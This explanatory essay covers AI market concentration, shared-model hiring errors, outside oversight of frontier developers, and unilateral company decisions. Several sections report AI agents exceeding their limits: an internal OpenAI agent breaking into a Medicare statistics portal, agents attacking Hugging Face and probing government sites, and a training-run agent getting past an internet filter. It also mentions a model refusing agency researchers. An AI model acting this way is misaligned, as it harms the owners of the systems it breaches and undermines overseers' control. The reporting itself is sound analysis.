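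Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to all three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. There are 3,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers make independent errors or share a model. If the errors are independent, they affect 2,710 people, of whom 2,430 are rejected once, 270 twice and only 10 by all three employers. If the employers share a model, all three reject the same 1,000 people. An audit that measured each employer's error rate would give the same result in both cases.

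Bias can raise the ratio without any shared model. Suppose the three employers use unrelated models, but each wrongly rejects 18% of qualified women and 2% of qualified men. With equal numbers of women and men, each employer still rejects 10% overall. If the errors are otherwise independent, about 0.29% of applicants are rejected everywhere and the ratio is 2.9. A shared model that wrongly rejects 10% of each group has no gender bias, but its ratio is 100. Every employer can therefore wrongly reject the same person even when groups are treated equally, and a fairness test that compares groups will not detect that harm.

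The ratio's maximum depends on the failure rate. If each of three employers rejected half of all applicants, the ratio could not exceed 4, even if all three used the same model. A low ratio in that market could still mean that many people were rejected by all three employers.

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure in 2022 to test whether shared components make systems fail the same people. They trained models for several tasks using credit and census data, giving some models the same examples and others separate examples from the same source. Models that shared examples generally failed the same individuals more often, though both sets of models had almost identical error rates. Homogenization was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which the measure was close to 1.

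Experiments with sharing a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to their own tasks, gave mixed results. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed in more homogeneous ways than models adapted from a common foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of the small face dataset. Sharing a foundation model therefore doesn't automatically lead to shared failures, and how developers adapt the model matters.

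### Evidence from real applicants

The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues is the best evidence that this happens outside the laboratory. It covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that used pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. That comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. The study's own baseline allowed for this, and the observed rate was above it however many positions people applied to.

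Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, were rejected from all ten. Because this group is small, the larger groups of people who applied to fewer positions provide better evidence.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Those companies used different screening methods, so the contrast suggests that the single vendor caused the overlap. But the two datasets also differ in countries, job levels and type of test, and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

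The main uncertainty is how many of the rejections were mistakes, because the study had no independent measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Good recruiters working separately would also have rejected anyone who was unsuitable for every position they tried. In a simulation, the researchers scored 939 applicants from a random sample with 495 pymetrics models, and each applicant passed at least 52, which makes total unsuitability less likely. Applicants would still have needed 25 applications to related positions to cut the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

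*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that exclusion of this kind need not raise unemployment. If firms have 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people will be without work however the firms hire. It adds that rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next chooses from a smaller pool. This is right about the number of jobs, but it does not settle who goes without one. When firms make independent errors, the ten people without work are likely to change from one round of hiring to the next. A shared algorithm that keeps making the same mistake can leave out the same ten each time, and long unemployment does more damage than a short spell.

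### More suppliers, similar mistakes

Having more suppliers remedies monoculture only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same ones. The study compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a set of 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

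Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers to each question, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

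Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody has publicly stated any connection between them. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, an applicant can be rejected twice because two models make the same mistake.

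Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model for the same job description, they would have chosen the same quarter, leaving 75% without an interview. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than a single model would have, but far more than independent decisions would have.

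Having more suppliers does not necessarily make errors more varied. A market could look competitive on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index while its products turned away many of the same people. Errors could also vary in a concentrated market if one company deliberately sold models that differ from each other. To find out whether people have real alternatives, competition authorities would have to test the models on the same cases and compare their mistakes.

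The models in the résumé test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. But if more accurate models still tend to make more similar errors, the errors of frontier models should have become more alike since then.

In the same simulations, sharing a model also had advantages for applicants. When each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher if all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked at random. Employers did worst with a single shared model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan predicted, and best with the latest models from different companies.

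### One correction for everyone

A defender of shared models could also argue that they are easier to repair. If a thousand employers use the same biased model, a single correction reaches every applicant, whereas with a thousand different biased models somebody has to find and fix the fault in each. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a similar benefit in machine learning, where improvements to a widely shared dataset or model have helped everyone who built on it.

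This advantage may outweigh the harms of monoculture when a fault is known and the developer wants to fix it. In the example of the three employers, one update could help all 1,000 people whom the shared model rejects everywhere. But a bad update spreads just as quickly. If a correction overshoots, as it did in the 2024 OpenAI model, every employer's preference shifts at once. The employers usually can't repair the model, so the applicants have to wait for the developer to do it.

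Shared errors also make faults harder to find. Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader inflates the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was often greater for models from the grader's own company. An employer that checks one model against a similar one may take their agreement as confirmation even when both are wrong.

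### Failures that have nothing to do with bias

Some failures of a shared model, most simply an outage, harm everyone who relies on it, however fairly it treats them. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using algorithms from HireVue, a hiring-software company. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers. In this hypothetical case, employers could read applications by hand, at least for a while. A hospital that had stopped training staff to work without a model would have more trouble.

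Security flaws spread the same way. Writers on computer security have long compared shared software to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. If many companies build on one model, an attacker who learns how to make it reveal confidential data can try the same method on all of them, and debiasing the model would not prevent this.

Users can also lose access to a model that works well. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic said it had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a Trump administration directive meant to prevent foreign nationals from using them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026), these export controls were the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Two days later Carney, Canada's prime minister,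 said this "can happen with overreliance on certain models". He added that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify.

Carney also compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis and called for "redundancy and diversity" (Dayanc, 2026, *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance*). Kleinberg and Raghavan made a similar comparison in earlier research on monoculture, quoting the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argued that lenders' methods of assessing credit had grown so alike that they failed together when economic conditions changed.

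Fable 5 had been widely available for only about a week, and Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected customers, so few organisations can have come to depend on either. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly access can disappear than of the damage this does. Because the order came from a government rather than from Anthropic, a second supplier subject to the same government may not be a reliable backup. A Canadian hospital that divided its work between two American companies would be protected if one had an outage, but it would lose both if a directive covered them.

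## How concentration weakens outside oversight

A hospital with only one possible supplier needs somebody else to check on that supplier. Regulators, courts, researchers and journalists can do some of the checking. They need access to the system and to records of what it has done, the expertise to understand both, independence from the company, and the power to compel the company when it refuses. A food inspector has all four. She can enter the kitchen, she knows what spoiled meat looks like, the restaurant doesn't pay her, and she can close it. All four are harder to secure when few companies hold the most capable AI, though concentration is rarely the only reason.

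### Models that outsiders don't know about

When a company releases a model, users notice faults and complain, and the company often responds. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this public scrutiny as a form of accountability that internal deployment lacks. Inside the company, a model may also run with different settings and wider privileges than customers get. If it helps build the next model, decisions about its internal use affect what the public receives later.

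According to the same paper, regulators can demand little information about how companies use AI systems internally, because most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety risks, argues that outside researchers understand internally deployed systems less well than any others. It acknowledges that its own account is limited by a large gap in information about how companies use such systems. The report adds that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, depending on how regulators interpret them.

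A frontier developer's unreleased model may have no equivalent that anyone else can study. Open-weight models help only a little, because they lag behind. Start-ups can hide prototypes too, but outsiders can usually guess what those prototypes do because other firms sell something similar.

Companies also disclose less about the models they do release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they make public, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included several companies for the first time.

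One indicator covers how a developer acquired its training data. OpenAI's documentation for its o3 and o4-mini models mentions public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* concluded that this left the exact methods unclear. An outsider who found a bias in one of those models would have trouble tracing it to its source.

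The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and they ranked in the middle, so it doesn't show that dominance makes companies secretive. The explanation given in the index is that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very high one. That would explain why embarrassment alone hasn't made companies much more open, and why outsiders may need a stronger way to get information.

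### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into an Australian government website. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the break-in, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

- **19 June, Australian time.** An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.
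- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September.** The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
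- **15 September.** They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about four days later.

The direct damage seems to have been small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private data about individuals. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that it had found no evidence of its models reaching patient records.

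OpenAI did not tell the government about the breach for 83 days, and for up to 54 of those days it apparently hadn't noticed the breach itself. An inspector who read the company's incident records in July would have found nothing about Medicare, and would have had to search billions of runs to find the breach. OpenAI knew about the breach for the other 29 days, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". A duty to report incidents within three days would have shortened this second delay but not the first.

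Australian government systems also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later agreed at the inquiry that the intrusion might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. The government is considering mandatory incident reporting.

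A small company could have been just as slow to tell anyone, so the case is better evidence about internal deployment than about concentration. Outsiders can also notice a secret model when it damages something of theirs, though that is too late to prevent the damage. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

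### Why bias is often easier to find

Outside researchers can test a released model for bias without the company's help. They can query it and compare its answers for different groups, as in the hiring audits described earlier, but they can't do this with a model they don't know exists.

The contrast is weaker for systems that companies sell only to other companies. An applicant whom pymetrics rejected could see only her own result, and she couldn't submit a thousand invented applicants to compare. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities in individual positions because they had data on real applications. Banks' scoring models and insurers' pricing models are often closed in the same way.

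Even researchers who can query a system may hesitate to do so because of the legal risk. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where speakers broadly agreed that outside evaluators need more legal protection. They meant both researchers who look for biased decisions and those who test whether a system will help with bioweapons.

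Outsiders can check a system more easily if they can query it, and biased systems may be open or closed. Even when a biased hiring system is closed, a rejected applicant knows that the employer assessed her. She can complain, and a court can order the employer to produce its records. With an undisclosed internal model, there may be no applicant to complain and no reason for a court to request records. The model could also be badly biased, and the secrecy would then hide the bias too.

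### Who has the expertise

Universities used to train most of the people who could check a company's claims, and employed many of them. But in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models also rose, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A professor can understand how such a model works in general without ever having trained one or seen the records of a training run.

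The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little outside expertise there was in 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from another nonprofit. They had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

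More staff would have helped them, but few such people exist outside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum itself calls the third-party field "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay for their work.

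Outside evaluators also need computing power, most of which belongs to the large technology companies. For the assessments it announced in November, OpenAI will supply two evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, with the tools and compute for their "independent testing". This is practical because neither could easily afford to run a frontier model thousands of times, but it also lets the company being tested decide how many experiments the evaluators can run.

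Concentration explains only part of the shortage. The science of evaluation is also immature, and even the companies' own staff have trouble with it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that test results may reveal little about a model outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators would still face that problem if there were a hundred frontier developers, though they would have more places to practise.

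### Who chooses the examiner

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host outside "embedded evaluators" with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

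Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid part of the problem.

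Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Both companies partly disputed this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Trade secrets are a real concern, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. But readers may be unable to judge the danger without the details a company most wants to protect.

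OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four assessors, on 16 November. The terms below come from statements by OpenAI and the assessors, as quoted or summarised in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
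| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

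These terms fall well short of an employee's access. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism.)

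However, the assessors will see unreleased models and training records that no outsider could have seen a year earlier. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell its readers if OpenAI declines to attest to something. OpenAI also calls this a first phase. Still, the Transluce restriction matters a good deal, because the public has no other way to learn about internal models.

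Outsiders also get information about AI companies from employees. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

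In many industries, auditors depend on the companies that choose and pay them, and concentration makes this dependence worse by leaving auditors with few clients. An accounting firm with 1,000 equal clients loses 0.1% of its income when one leaves, while an evaluator that could work for only five equal clients, all frontier developers, would lose a fifth. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave an embedded team with a single client. Large companies can also buy the firms that examine them. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

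### Money and the power to compel

A government can order a company to open its records if legislators have given it the authority. Companies try to influence whether legislators do so, and each company has more to gain from trying when its industry is concentrated. Suppose a new rule would cost an industry $1 billion and a campaign against it would cost $10 million. If five equal companies share the $1 billion, each would lose $200 million and could sensibly pay for the campaign alone. If 1,000 equal companies share it, each would lose $1 million, and none would pay unless many others did. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

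AI companies' spending on lobbying is rising quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the US watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae added up the companies' filings and got $5.79 million, a difference it attributes to accounting methods, so neither total is exact. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter.

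These sums are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI reported spending $1.53 million for the quarter. At that rate it would spend about $6 million a year, less than 0.01% of the annual revenue that Axios's sources reported, so it could spend many times more with little effect on its finances.

Election spending was much larger, but it went to both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and has Amodei among its donors, spent more than $63 million. Both totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

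The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, was a candidate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million in spending by the two networks on that race, out of $50.7 million across all the primaries. NDTV Profit, whose figures are slightly higher, reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

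His defeat could still frighten other legislators away from regulation, but it also caused a backlash. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Leading the Future later spent modestly on the general election, mostly in safe seats, which makes its record of 41 winners among 48 candidates less impressive than it looks. Public First backed 17 candidates, and ten won, including those who wrote sweeping state AI laws in Colorado and California. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

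Spending by a few rich companies has therefore not produced a common policy, partly because their leaders disagree about what it should be. But voters who distrust AI had no comparable fund, and people from inside the industry paid for much of the debate over how to regulate it. Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI also develops frontier models, put more than $445 million into the same elections, far more than both networks combined. A federal bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents of regulation can block one with 41 senators.

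### Are a few companies easier to watch?

Concentration also helps an overseer, because it leaves fewer companies to oversee. Suppose a government employs 100 specialists who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 22,000 days. With five frontier developers, it can devote 4,400 days a year to each, enough to keep 20 people there permanently. With 1,000 developers, it has 22 days for each, and the specialists would spend much of that time learning how the company's systems work. For comparison, the Hugging Face investigation had three people and six days.

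Concentration also makes some kinds of oversight easier. Six companies could sign the White House accord at one meeting, whereas a thousand would have needed an association to negotiate for them, and some would have refused to join. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. A large company has revenue to pay court fines and a reputation to protect. Government institutes can also build working relationships with a few developers over years. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements of this kind with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Inspectors cannot visit everyone who has an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

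This is a good argument, and it may be decisive for finding out what the most capable systems can do. But it assumes that the overseer has access to the company. A small restaurant can't refuse a food inspector, and if she closes it, its customers can eat elsewhere. When a government depends on a company for its hospitals and army, closing that company would hurt the government too. CNBC describes Trump as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, which suggests that the industry's size already makes enforcement harder.

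An inspector's mistake also affects more of the industry when there are few companies. If she is too friendly with one of five developers, she may miss problems in a fifth of the industry, compared with a small part of it if there were 1,000. With so few employers in the field, she may also hope to work for that company one day.

The number of companies thus matters less than how much authority regulators have over them. A regulator that can enter companies' premises and punish them would probably oversee five developers better than 1,000. If it lacks those powers, the five can set the terms of their own oversight, as OpenAI largely did in November.

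### What governments can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $70 billion in revenue could be fined up to $2.1 billion, so the threat is serious. But the Act's duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and it is much less clear what the Commission could demand about a model that a company in San Francisco uses only internally.

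Some American states have gone further on internal use and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write those assessments themselves, so the state learns mostly about the risks they chose to look for. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores championed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. In the Medicare case, the 72 hours would not have started until OpenAI found the breach. OpenAI would have had to report it only if it counted as serious enough, and then to New York rather than to the Australian government.

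Authorities can also use older, more general powers. The Federal Trade Commission has sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy, Infobae reports. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure as a public benefit corporation. They obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), including a duty for directors to consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI needed their consent, and they may not have it again.

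On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, and counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta wants a court to order changes in how the company works, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as writing that the true extent of its violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency. If the case goes forward, his lawyers can ask the court for internal records that the four assessors might not be allowed to publish.

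## Decisions that one company can take alone

Bonta's lawsuit concerns decisions that OpenAI had already made without needing anyone else's permission. In 2026, frontier developers also decided for themselves who would get their most dangerous capabilities, when to stop training, which safety promises to keep and which uses to refuse. People outside the companies bore many of the consequences, and few of them could reverse the decisions.

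### Who receives a capability

A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair it and attackers break into it, so it matters who gets the model first. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It instead gave access to selected organisations that build or maintain important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. In May, Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that officials were handling across the government, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

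The programme probably protected many people it left out. When a partner repairs a flaw in a common operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small company whose billing software runs in 300 clinics might have to search for flaws in that software without the model, and if Anthropic turned it down, it could appeal only to Anthropic. If Anthropic chose partners for their ability to repair software, leaving the company out wasn't allocative harm, because it did not single out a group unfairly, but the company could still object that it had no say in the decision.

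OpenAI made a similar decision on 1 September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, an Axios report from that month, said that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release under a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, but could not have blocked the release or changed the list of testers.

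### When to stop and when to resume

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that the September incident triggered this pause, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

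Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model internally.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI didn't need any outside body's agreement for these steps, and no outside body could have prevented it from resuming. Most of the losses from a pause fall on the company and its customers, while much of the harm from resuming too early falls on other people. Suppose another month's pause would cost OpenAI $500 million and prevent an expected $800 million of damage, of which OpenAI would have to pay $200 million. The pause would leave society $300 million better off overall, but OpenAI $300 million worse off. Lawsuits such as Bonta's can narrow this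 gap if they make the company pay for more of the damage.

### Which promises to keep

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

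A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But the new condition may rarely be met. The lead among released models changes roughly every seven weeks, so hardly any company has a significant lead for long.

Under the previous version, Anthropic's board had to approve changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Governments, customers and employees who had relied on the pledge had no comparable role, nor did people whom an inadequately protected model might harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and lets the state fine them if they don't. It also lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a company can avoid a fine by rewriting a promise it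 would otherwise break.

### Which uses to refuse

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, about a different set of limits. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out these facts, which neither side disputed.

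Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract terms for three months. Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, which is a technical judgement that draws on a developer's special knowledge. It also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The second argument is partly a political judgement, and legislators would normally decide how to fill a gap in the law.

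Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The contractors also faced losses, and Americans whom the Department might surveil had no part in the negotiations.

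The Department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explain why.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
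|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

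The courts also differed over how much control Anthropic had. Judge Rita Lin in California noted that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Department used Claude. The appeals court focused on the model itself and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates. The majority also cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had described such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. The evidence of unreliability was thin, but the worry has some basis, because a developer's training choices still affect what a model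 refuses long after the customer installs it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The same day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic against the first designation, but the second allows the Department to exclude Anthropic's products from defence contracts.

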